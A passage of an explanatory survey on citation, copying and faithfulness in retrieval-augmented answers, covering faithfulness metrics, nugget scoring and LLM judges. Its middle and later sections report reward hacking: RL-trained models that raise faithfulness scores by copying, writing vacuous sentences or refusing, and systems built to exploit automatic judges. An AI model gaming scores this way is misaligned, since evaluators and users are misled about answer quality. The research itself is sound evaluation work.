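The words between the quotations can also cause errors. Long and colleagues had a language model judge how often answers forced a connection between unrelated facts. For the three largest of the four models they prompted, the version with linking sentences was rated worst in eight of nine comparisons. In the bread answer, replacing the harmless "however" with "therefore" would have added a claim that neither passage contains.

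### What copying costs the reader

Copying can make an answer less useful while improving its citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in early 2023 with 1,450 queries each. Annotators rated how helpful each response seemed and checked its citations. On average, only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that supported their sentence, was 74.5%.

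Citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this. The cited page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may have little to do with the question or the rest of the response.

This is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It presumably compares the average scores of the four systems, and four pairs of unrelated scores would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. The systems also differed in many ways besides copying. NeevaAI, for example, left nearly 23% of the queries unanswered, while the others answered almost all of them.

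The experiment by Worledge and colleagues isolates the effect of copying better. They had GPT-4 write quoted answers, in which 82% of the words were inside quotations, and then rewrite each one as a paraphrased, an entailed and an abstractive answer, so all four versions started from the same evidence. For comparison, they had GPT-4 answer without sources and used Google's tools to add citations afterwards. Thirty-one crowd workers evaluated the answers to 480 questions. The table gives the average length of the answers and the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, which is calculated from the published counts.

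| | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 60 |
| Entailed | 85% | 33 |
| Abstractive, rewritten from the quoted answer | 76% | 38 |
| GPT-4 without sources, citations added afterwards | 43% | 34 |

Raters generally found answers more useful the further they moved from quotation, with the largest improvement at the entailed answers. When a quoted answer did not get the top rating for usefulness, the entailed version got it in 90% of cases and the paraphrased version in 65%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because an answer selected for its low rating will often look worse than its alternatives by chance. The raters judged only whether an answer seemed useful, and often couldn't have known whether it was correct.

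Worledge and colleagues describe a trade-off between usefulness and citation. Between the two extremes, a list of excerpts and GPT-4 answering without sources, usefulness rises by as much as 200% and the share of properly cited sentences falls by as much as half. Support fell by only about five percentage points between the quoted and the entailed answers, so drawing a conclusion from quotations that the model has already selected seems to reduce support only slightly. Most of the loss came when the model added claims of its own or wrote first and looked for sources later.

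Readers took over 40% longer to check a sentence even when the quotations were only reworded, and up to three times as long as for a quoted sentence when citations were added afterwards. The difference is smaller for a whole answer, because the entailed answers had only a little over half as many sentences as the quoted ones.

The quoted answers failed in different ways depending on the question. For questions that required combining facts from several sources, like the one about the film directors, just over half of the less useful answers (about one in seven of all quoted answers to these questions) gave the premises without the conclusion. For medical questions, the usual problem was length. Someone who asked how often to check their blood sugar received nine quotations, including one about pricking a finger. When the question asked for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, the quotations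 contained words such as "bicameral" and "synodical".

Copying a sentence without its context can also leave out the answer. One quoted answer to the question of who played Jack's mother in the series *30 Rock* began "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy". The sentence is accurate and on topic, but "she" refers to someone named earlier in the source. The abstractive version gave the name, Elaine Stritch.

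### When copying is enough

Copying is a legitimate way to answer when the passages already contain the answer in a form the reader can use, as they often do for definitions, instructions and the wording of a law. CLAPNQ's annotators took nearly every word of their answers from the passage. A list of quotations can also be a complete answer, as it is for the actors who played the Beast. The system still has to choose the right text and keep enough context for the reader to understand it.

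A copied answer can help the reader but be of little use for testing the system. When Liu and colleagues used the titles of WikiHow articles as queries, the search engines largely copied or paraphrased those articles. Someone who wants to know how to cut an avocado may well be happy with such an answer, but it shows only that the system can find an article from its title. The researchers therefore replaced the titles with keywords.

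Copying may also be enough when readers intend to draw their own conclusions. Worledge and colleagues give the example of lawyers who need the relevant parts of case documents and will write the argument themselves. For them, a quotation that is easy to check is more useful than a fluent summary. A patient with the same documents would probably need an explanation of them.

If the question asks for a decision, a comparison or an explanation that no passage contains, copied sentences can only be evidence for the answer. The model should write the conclusion itself and show the quotations next to it, much as GopherCite does with a single claim. For the bread question, it would give the advice first, then the two sentences about mould and staleness as reasons.

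When the evidence leaves the question open, the model should state this explicitly. A reader who sees only two conflicting quotations can't tell whether the sources actually disagree or the system never tried to reconcile them.

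## Why copied sentences pass faithfulness scores

The retrieved passages almost always support a sentence copied from them, so a system can raise its faithfulness score (the share of its sentences that the passages support) by copying more, even if the sentences it writes itself are as unreliable as before. Pham and colleagues measured the size of this effect, then trained models on the score to see what they would learn.

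### What copying adds to the score

Under the test for copying, a word in the answer counts as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also occurs in the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words do, and otherwise it counts as authored.

A sentence can count as copied even when the source passage doesn't support it. Suppose a passage says that bread goes stale faster in the fridge than at room temperature, and the answer says "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge than in the freezer." Eight of the answer's eleven words match the passage, so the sentence counts as copied, but the passage doesn't support the comparison with the freezer.

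Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, so that $1-\rho$ is the share that are authored. If the checker finds support for a share $s_a$ of the authored sentences and a share $s_c$ of the copied ones, the authored sentences contribute $(1-\rho)\,s_a$ to the score and the copied ones contribute $\rho\,s_c$. Adding the two and collecting the terms with $\rho$ gives

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

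When copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, the faithfulness score rises linearly with the share copied. For example, suppose a hypothetical model has support for 85% of its authored sentences and 96% of its copied ones. If it copies 30% of its sentences, it scores $0.85+0.3\times 0.11=0.883$. If it copies 70%, it scores 0.927, although 15% of its authored sentences are still unsupported. To reach 0.927 while copying only 30%, it would need support for about 91% of its authored sentences, which is much harder to achieve than copying more.

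The equation is true by arithmetic, but the example also assumes that the two support rates stay the same as the model copies more. A model might use copied sentences to replace the authored sentences it is most likely to get wrong. The support rate of the remaining authored sentences would then rise too, even though the model had not become better at writing them.

### How much safer copied sentences are

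Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four models, two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3. The questions came from ASQA, CLAPNQ, ELI5 and RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with the unsupported parts marked by people. On average across the models, authored sentences were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. The gap was largest on ELI5, where the checker rejected 23.9% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences and 3.0% of its copied ones.

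Part of this gap could come from the checker, since checker models tend to accept text that resembles the passage. When authored sentences are split into thirds by their similarity to the closest passage sentence, the checker accepted 91% of the top third and 75% of the bottom third. But human labels on RAGTruth's 131,087 sentences show an even wider gap, with errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. The error rate falls steadily as the copy share rises, from 13.7% in the lowest tenth of sentences to 0.6% in the highest.

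The checker is therefore mostly right to accept copied sentences. But the source's writer composed them, so their support is not evidence that the model can state a fact correctly in its own words. Using the score can increase copying even if nobody trains a model on it. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of the eight answers to each question, the copy share rose for every model and dataset.

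### Comparing systems that copy equally

The same problem came up earlier in research on summarization. *FEQA* (2020) observed that models make more factual errors when they reword the source more. If so, a new method could appear to make summaries more faithful when it only makes the model copy more. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) proposed comparing each method with an ordinary model that copies just as much.

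To get such models, they sorted the training summaries into four groups by how many of their words came from the source, and trained a separate BART model on each group. Annotators judged whether each model's summaries of 200 articles were faithful. The table gives the results on Gigaword, where a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. The last column is an estimate of how faithful an ordinary model with the same amount of copying would be, found by drawing straight lines between the four groups' results.

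| Model | Words found in the source | Judged faithful | Ordinary model with equal copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the most reworded quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Trained on the second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Trained on the third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
| Trained on everything | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
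| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE are earlier methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict, and DAE trains only on the words that an automatic checker considers factual. Both produce more faithful text than the model trained on everything, but neither is more faithful than an ordinary model that copies as much. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the two methods' improvement came from copying.

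On Gigaword, this conclusion seems too strong. Loss Truncation gained nearly four points in faithfulness over the model trained on everything, while copying only about three points more. Between the third and fourth groups, copying rises by three points but faithfulness by less than one. Loss Truncation was still no better than training on summaries that copy more, which is reason enough to report copying alongside faithfulness. With only 200 articles, differences of a point or two could also be due to chance.

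Ladhak and colleagues' selector takes one summary from each of the four models and picks the most reworded one that passes a trained checker. It did better than an ordinary model that copied as much, so more rewording doesn't have to mean more errors.

### Training a model on the score

Developers increasingly use faithfulness scores as a reward in training, which gives a model a direct incentive to copy. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of eight answers, and the software scores each one. If answer $i$ scores $R_i$ and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer's advantage is

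$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training then makes every word of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The table shows results on ASQA. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it when given only the question, and the table reports vacuous sentences as a share of the supported authored sentences. Exact match is the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

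| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Faithfulness score | Copy share | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

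With plain GRPO, the faithfulness score nearly reached its maximum while the answers got worse. The share of answers with no sentences in the model's own words rose from 15% to 81%. Exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6, partly because a 14-word answer is rarely long enough to cover several readings of an ambiguous question. The prompt included an instruction to write a complete answer in the model's own words, but the score didn't measure whether the model followed it.

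Copying is evidently only one way to write sentences that pass the faithfulness checker. Llama-3.1-8B learned to write vague sentences instead. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its faithfulness score was 99.8, but its exact match was 0.5.

DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs in which both answers copied about equally, the copy share still rose, to 44.9%. This suggests that training a model to prefer better-supported answers itself leads the model to use more of the passages' wording.

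### What happens when training penalises the shortcut

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is a model with

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

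Pham and colleagues tested only one penalty strength, the method's default of $\beta=0.04$. In the invented case, two answers score 0.883 and 0.927 because one copies more. At the default strength, training would favour the higher-scoring answer by a factor of $e^{0.044/0.04}\approx 3$ compared with the original model. If $\beta$ were ten times larger, the factor would be about 1.1. The factor always stays above 1, so Pham and colleagues are right to argue that no penalty strength removes the incentive to copy. A strong penalty could make the incentive too small to matter, but the model would then also learn little else from the score.

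With this penalty, the copy share stayed about the same, but refusals more than doubled, answers became shorter, and more of their sentences were vacuous.

Penalising copying directly worked even less well. Pham and colleagues subtracted $\lambda$ times the answer's copy share from the reward and set $\lambda$ to the difference between $s_c$ and $s_a$ in the model's own answers, so that a copied sentence would on average earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell sharply, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of ASQA questions and 95.4% of ELI5 questions. These refusals probably account for most of its high share of vacuous sentences, since a refusal makes no claim about the subject that a checker could reject.

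Some refusals are correct, and the prompt told the models to say so if the passages didn't contain the answer. But across all four models and five datasets (the four above and ExpertQA), a language model judged that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of refusals by models trained with the copy penalty.

### Crediting only authored sentences

Pham and colleagues see a second fault in how GRPO assigns credit: it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In one example, the first answer has two supported authored sentences and a copied one, so it scores 1. The second has two supported authored sentences and an unsupported one, so it scores 2/3. GRPO gives every sentence in the first answer an advantage of +1 and every sentence in the second −1. It therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely.

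Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied or if the checker accepts it from the question alone. Otherwise, its credit depends on the checker's estimate $p$ of the probability that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p)=\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}.$$

The credit is 0 up to $p=0.5$, about 0.26 at $p=0.6$, about 0.85 at $p=0.9$ and 1 at $p=1$. A sentence the checker barely accepts therefore earns much less than one it scores near 1.

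ASC then computes each sentence's advantage by comparing its credit with the credit of every sentence in the group's eight answers, instead of comparing whole answers. If the two answers in the example were the entire group and the checker were certain about each sentence, the four good sentences would each get an advantage of about +0.7, and the copied sentence and the unsupported sentence would each get about −1.4. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

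To test ASC, Pham and colleagues trained the four models on ASQA and RAGTruth and evaluated them on all five datasets, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. They used a different language model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, to judge which authored sentences were unsupported. The unsupported share fell in all 20 combinations, by a median of 38%. The average across datasets fell from 4.7% to 2.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.9% to 16.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%, as measured by a separate checker that wasn't used in training, so the models didn't become more reliable just by writing less.

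ASC also lowered the copy share, the share of vacuous sentences and the refusal rate in every combination. Both extra tests seem necessary. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than before training, and without the test for vacuous sentences, its error rate on ExpertQA was 7.5% instead of 3.7%.

The absolute error rates depend heavily on the threshold applied to Gemma's judgements. Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as an error only if Gemma gave a probability below $3.5\times10^{-10}$ that it was supported, because this threshold agreed best with human labels on part of RAGTruth. They also had people label sentences by Llama-3.1-8B on 250 ELI5 questions, without telling them which version of the model had written each sentence. The annotators labelled 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after it, a reduction of about a quarter, compared with 38% using Gemma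 on the same model and dataset. The human sample is small, so the two results are compatible, but the true improvement could well be smaller than the one measured with Gemma.

Whole answers improved less clearly. Two language models compared ASC's answers with the original model's and chose ASC's 51% and 49% of the time, counting ties as half. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, a difference that could easily be chance. All the other training methods did worse, producing answers that the two language models chose less often than the original model's on average.

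ASC also has some weaknesses:

- The copy test only compares words, so a sentence that closely paraphrases the passage counts as authored. The trained models don't seem to have exploited this, since they wrote fewer near-copies than the originals in 17 of the 20 combinations.
- None of the tests looks for repetition, so a model could earn credit twice by stating the same supported fact in different words.
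- ASC gives an accurate quotation the same credit as an invented claim, namely none. This makes it a poor choice for lawyers and other readers who want the exact wording.
- It discourages refusals even when they are right. According to Gemma, the passages did not answer the question in 85% of the cases where the original models refused. ASC's models answered most of these questions anyway, and Gemma usually preferred the refusal.

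The largest model had only 9 billion parameters, and each competing method was trained only once per model. The paper is an October 2026 preprint that other researchers have not yet replicated, so it is too early to say whether ASC would work as well on the much larger models behind commercial search assistants.

### Claims that are true of almost anyone

Uninformative sentences also inflate scores that measure whether claims are true instead of whether the retrieved passages support them. FActScore, for example, breaks a biography into short claims and reports factual precision, the share of those claims that Wikipedia supports. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score.

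Mistral-7B, a small open model, normally wrote biographies with a factual precision of 54.0%. Its score rose to 83.0% when it was trained to be uninformative and to 78.0% when it was trained to repeat easy facts. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after it was trained to be uninformative.

Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It starts from a list of statements that hold for nearly every subject, such as "this is a person" or "this person is famous". An auxiliary model estimates $P(c\mid h)$, the probability that claim $c$ is true given such a statement $h$, and the claim's weight is

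$$w(c)=\min_h\left[-\ln P(c\mid h)\right].$$

A claim that is 95% likely for anyone on the list has a weight of about 0.05, while one that is 1% likely has a weight of about 4.6. CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. If a biography says that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 and that he was a pilot, only the first claim counts.

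With the filter, the normal biographies scored 49.6%, the uninformative ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's uninformative biographies fell to 0.7%. The filter lowers the scores of ordinary text only slightly, at least for biographies, and removes most of the benefit of padding. Jiang and colleagues caution that the filter depends on the accuracy of the models that judge which claims imply others, and that it may not stop every form of gaming.

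Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to exploit the score, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary systems do so. But Llama-3.1-8B produced "A song was released" just by maximising its reward. Of the two remedies, only ASC checks whether a sentence goes beyond the question, but CORE also catches repetition.

### Answers with nothing to contradict

It is even easier to get a high score from a tool that checks only for contradictions, as DeepEval does. If an answer makes $K$ claims, of which the passages support $S$ and contradict $X$, the score from such a tool is $1-X/K$, while a score based on support is $S/K$. Claims that the passages don't mention count as faithful in the first score but not in the second. Without any passages, $S$ and $X$ are both zero, so the first score is 1 and the second is 0.

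This explains why DeepEval gave a faithfulness score of 0.978 to answers written without passages. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports this score, calls it an artefact, and recommends reading faithfulness together with answer relevancy, which measures how directly an answer addresses the question. Relevancy was 0.287 without passages and between 0.658 and 0.701 with them.

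The researchers take the low relevancy as evidence that GPT-4o-mini, the model they used, knows too little to answer these questions from memory. But their prompt could also explain it, because it instructed the model to use only the retrieved documents and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if they weren't enough. A model that received no documents and followed this instruction would get a low relevancy score however much it knew. Refusals probably aren't the whole explanation, since the researchers describe the answers as generic biomedical text, but they don't report how many answers were refusals.

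Faithfulness scores also revealed little about whether the retrieved passages were relevant. Across the five retrieval methods, the score for how many of them were relevant ranged from 0.671 to 0.852, but faithfulness varied by less than 0.01. A model can faithfully repeat a passage even if the passage doesn't help answer the question.

### What a support check shows about Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results, with links to the pages they are based on. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, divided the overviews into 98,020 separate claims, removed repetitions and compared each claim with the cited pages.

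| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| No cited page addresses it | 7.0% |

The cited pages therefore supported about 89% of the claims. A tool that looked only for contradictions would have scored the same overviews at about 96%, because it would have passed every claim that the cited pages don't address.

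The 11% figure is probably too high, and the researchers treat it as an upper limit, according to their university (WashU, 2026). They could not fully collect posts from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, and some pages, such as weather forecasts, may have changed before they were saved. Human annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 verdicts, including all 20 in which it had found no support. That is reassuring, but with only 20 no-support verdicts checked, the error rate for that kind of verdict could still be up to about 14%.

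Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews. With about 13 claims per overview, that share would be roughly 22% if unsupported claims were spread at random. The unsupported claims therefore seem to cluster in certain overviews. This may be because the researchers were unable to collect a page that several claims depended on, or because overviews about fast-changing events contain more errors.

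The check measures how often a reader who followed the links could confirm what Google wrote. One overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but the cited page said the spacecraft would only loop around it. Another said that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentions. The second claim may well be true even though the sources don't support it. A supported claim can also be false if the cited page is wrong.

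The check can't show how reliable Google's own wording is, because the 89% covers both copied claims and claims Google worded itself. If 98% of the copied claims had support, the support rate for the rest would be 80% with half of all claims copied, or about 87% with only a fifth copied.

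## Scoring by expected facts and LLM judges

A faithfulness score measures whether the passages support an answer's sentences, so an answer can score well even if it omits facts the reader needed. To detect such omissions, nugget scoring has an assessor or an LLM judge (a language model used for grading) check each answer for the expected facts, or nuggets.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) introduced the method in 2003 for questions that ask for a definition. The US standards agency NIST organises TREC as a yearly series of tests, called tracks, in which research groups run their systems on the same questions.

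### From documents to a score

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues) describes how NIST's assessors create and use nuggets by hand. Systems write reports from news articles in four languages, for example on theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu. The assessors read the documents that the systems found and note the useful facts. Then they decide which questions a good report should answer and write each one down with its correct answers. They wrote an average of 16 of these question-and-answer nuggets per request. When language models generated nuggets in a trial run, using passages the assessors had highlighted, the average was 146, which suggests that much of the assessors' work is deciding what to leave out.

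The assessors then compare every sentence of every report with the nuggets and check whether the cited documents support it. They went through 24,399 sentences, of which 9,485 mentioned at least one nugget.

Auto-ARGUE is a program that keeps the human-written nuggets but leaves the matching to a language model, usually Llama 3.3 70B. One prompt asks whether a sentence answers a nugget correctly, and another asks whether the cited document supports the sentence. Suppose the list has $G$ nuggets and the report covers $C$ of them. If $S_n$ of the report's $S$ sentences contain a nugget and $K_s$ of its $K$ citations support their sentence, then

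$$\text{recall}=\frac{C}{G},\quad \text{density}=\frac{C}{S},\quad \text{relevant sentences}=\frac{S_n}{S},\quad \text{citation support}=\frac{K_s}{K}.$$

For example, a report might have 10 sentences with one citation each. If 6 of the sentences cover 8 of the 16 nuggets, and 9 of the citations support their sentences, then recall is 0.5, density is 0.8 nuggets per sentence, the share of relevant sentences is 0.6 and citation support is 0.9. Adding 10 sentences of padding would halve the density and leave recall unchanged.

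AutoNuggetizer automates the writing of nuggets as well. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in the TREC 2024 RAG track. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents and updates a list of at most 30 short statements as it goes. Each is labelled "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is nice to have. A language model then decides whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all. The score measures only recall, so citations and fluency need separate checks.

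For the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", Pradeep and colleagues show five of the automatic nuggets, four of them vital. A sample answer fully covers two of the four, including the capture and sale of slaves to Europeans, but misses that the rulers waged wars to capture more. They also show five nuggets from a list edited by human assessors, of which only one is vital, and the answer covers it. In these samples, the same answer covers half of the vital nuggets from the automatic list and all of those from the edited list.

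### What nuggets repair and what they leave out

Repeating the question, which earned a competitive ROUGE-L on ELI5, gains very little here. The question about African rulers doesn't mention firearms or wars, so repeating it wouldn't cover those nuggets. The judge also compares meanings, so it doesn't penalize a correct answer for unusual wording.

An answer can still earn credit for a vaguely worded nugget by saying almost nothing. One vital nugget is that the rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale. The sample answer earned it with a closing remark that their involvement was crucial for the trade's success and expansion, which hardly goes beyond the question.

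The larger gap is that nobody scores how the facts fit together. Auto-ARGUE's measures count facts, sentences and citations, so shuffling a report's sentences would barely change its scores. The two quoted sentences about mould and stale bread would get full recall if the expected facts were the two they state, but the reader still wouldn't know where to keep the bread. An assessor could add a nugget for the conclusion, such as "Where should I keep bread that I'll eat today?" But assessors and language models build nuggets mainly from what the documents state, and the documents may not state the conclusion.

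### A system built like its own test

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, investigated how much a system can gain from knowing how Auto-ARGUE works. Their system, Crucible, produces a report in four steps:

1. A language model guesses the nuggets for the request, written as questions with answers, like the human ones.
2. A retriever finds 20 documents.
3. The model looks for passages that answer each guessed nugget and writes a short, self-contained sentence from each passage.
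4. The program keeps the sentences in which the model was most confident, up to 1, 5 or 20 per nugget, and joins them into a report with their sources as citations.

In one example, Crucible predicted the nugget "How many RoundUp cases has Bayer lost so far?" and produced a sentence saying that Bayer had lost three cases over an allegedly carcinogenic weedkiller ingredient. The assessors had a different nugget, about what the lawsuits allege, which the sentence also covered. A predicted nugget can therefore lead to credit even if it doesn't exactly match one of the assessors' nuggets.

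Crucible assembles its reports from extracted passages, and its usual version condenses each one. Dietz and Yang's *Crucible @ Rag4Reports* compares this version with one that copies the passages unchanged, in a 2026 competition based on the RAGTIME data. The citations supported 96.5% of the copied sentences and 68.4% of the condensed ones. The copying version also covered more nuggets (47.0% to 42.5%) and had the best combined score of all 16 entries.

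Dietz and Yang attribute the better coverage to extra facts in the copied passages, including some that the assessors had asked for but Crucible had not predicted. They also argue that the order of Crucible's sentences doesn't affect readability because each one makes sense by itself. That may be true of a list of findings, but order matters in an explanation where one step depends on another, and none of the competition's measures would reflect that difference.

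### What inside knowledge was worth

For the main experiment, Dietz and colleagues used 19 report requests from TREC's NeuCLIR 2024 track, with ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets per request without help from a language model. A system could more easily guess nuggets that a similar model had written. The table shows relative changes in Auto-ARGUE's scores, except in the last row.

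| What the system's builders know | How the experiment simulated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What the score rewards | Comparing Crucible with GINGER, a nugget-based system for another track | At least 16% to 100% higher, depending on the measure |
| The judge's prompt for citations | Removing sentences that fail Auto-ARGUE's own citation check | Citation support up 18% to 20% |
| The judge's prompt for nuggets | Removing sentences that don't cover the guessed nugget | Density up 11% to 140%, relevant sentences up 3% to 7% |
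| The assessors' nuggets | Giving Crucible the real list in place of its guesses | Recall up 44% to 59% |
| The nuggets and the prompts | Combining the real list with the filters | 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

The comparison with GINGER is the weakest evidence because the two systems also use different retrievers and methods, so knowledge of the score is only one possible reason for the gap. The filters isolate the effect of the prompts much better, since the rest of Crucible stays the same. Recall usually fell because the filters can only remove sentences.

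The near-perfect scores come from an extreme case that Dietz and colleagues set up deliberately. If recall and density are both close to 1, then $C\approx G$ and $C\approx S$, so the report is practically a list of the expected facts, with about one sentence for each.

Crucible is far from guessing the whole list by itself. When the team entered it in RAGTIME 2025, where it couldn't see the nuggets, its recall was 0.27, or 0.33 with better guesses. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude to generate nuggets about the Murchison meteorite and matched them with ten human ones. Two pairs asked for the same information, and the other eight were only related. This is a single topic, but it suggests that human nuggets are still fairly hard to predict.

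### Whether the gains are real

Dietz and colleagues say they don't believe the near-perfect scores represent real achievements. That seems right about the system, because the score no longer predicts how well Crucible would do on a new request, for which nobody would give it the list of nuggets. The reports may still be very useful to a reader if the nuggets list what that reader wanted to know and the reports cover them all with sound citations.

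By contrast, a system can use the citation filter on any request, and the filter would be a genuine improvement if people also found the remaining citations more reliable. The researchers had no human scores for their NeuCLIR reports, so they compared two reports on one request themselves. One came from basic Crucible, and the other was made with the real nuggets and the filters. They disagreed on which contained more relevant facts. Some liked the many figures on court cases and settlements in the basic report. The other report named the companies and people more clearly, and one team member found its citations more faithful. This is very little evidence, and it comes from people who knew what they were testing.

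Dietz and colleagues' TREC 2025 entries allow an indirect comparison of automatic and human citation scores. In RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE's citation support score rose from 0.83 to 0.99 with the filter, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. They conclude that the filter exposed a weakness in the automatic score.

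This is plausible, since a system that has already removed everything the judge rejects will score close to 1. But the two tracks differ in their questions, documents and exact measures, so the gap of 0.2 or more can't be attributed entirely to the judge. The human figures also don't rule out a real benefit from filtering. A direct test is now possible because RAGTIME has citation judgements, mostly by people, for its short reports, and an LLM judge could score the same reports for comparison.

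### When every system uses the judge

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, had already studied the same problem in retrieval. UMBRELA is a tool that has a language model grade how relevant a passage is to a query. The TREC 2024 RAG track used it alongside human assessors to rank 75 retrieval systems. Clarke and Dietz measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau. If two rankings put $A$ pairs of systems in the same order and $B$ pairs in opposite orders, then

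$$\tau=\frac{A-B}{A+B},$$

so the share of pairs in opposite orders is $(1-\tau)/2$. Over all 75 systems, tau was 0.89, which means the rankings disagreed on between 5% and 6% of pairs.

Because a tool that grades passages can also sort them, Clarke and Dietz re-ordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them again. The results consistently improved according to the human assessors, but UMBRELA's grades became less reliable for identifying the best system.

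| Systems compared | Tau for the original systems | Tau after all systems used UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Dietz and colleagues later summarise this as a fall from 0.89 to 0.63, but the first figure includes the 15 weakest systems, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. For the same 60 systems, the fall is from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, agreement was already poor before anyone used UMBRELA and fell only slightly.

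Some of the fall probably has a harmless cause. Sorting every system's results by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and any two measures will disagree more often about systems that are nearly equal. The assessors had also judged only 27 queries. The inflated scores are harder to attribute to harmless causes. On NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

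A real entry in the track shows how this can mislead. To exploit the automatic evaluation, a team from the University of Waterloo pooled results from 15 retrieval runs and had GPT-4o grade them. The entry came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one. Another of the team's entries used a language model to re-order the track's baseline results and moved from ninth to fourth place in the human ranking. Using a judge inside a system can evidently improve the system, but the same judge then measures that improvement poorly.

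Li and colleagues looked for the same effect with nuggets. Ten of the 59 RAGTIME systems they studied were based on Crucible and used Llama. When Llama also wrote the nuggets for the evaluation, these ten received inflated scores, and the ranking had a tau of only 0.32 with the one based on human nuggets. When Claude wrote the nuggets, tau was 0.73. Li and colleagues attribute this to circularity, which occurs when a system and its evaluation share tools. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the rankings from both sets of nuggets agreed equally well with a ranking in which people had also done the matching (0.505 each).

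### The case for automatic judging

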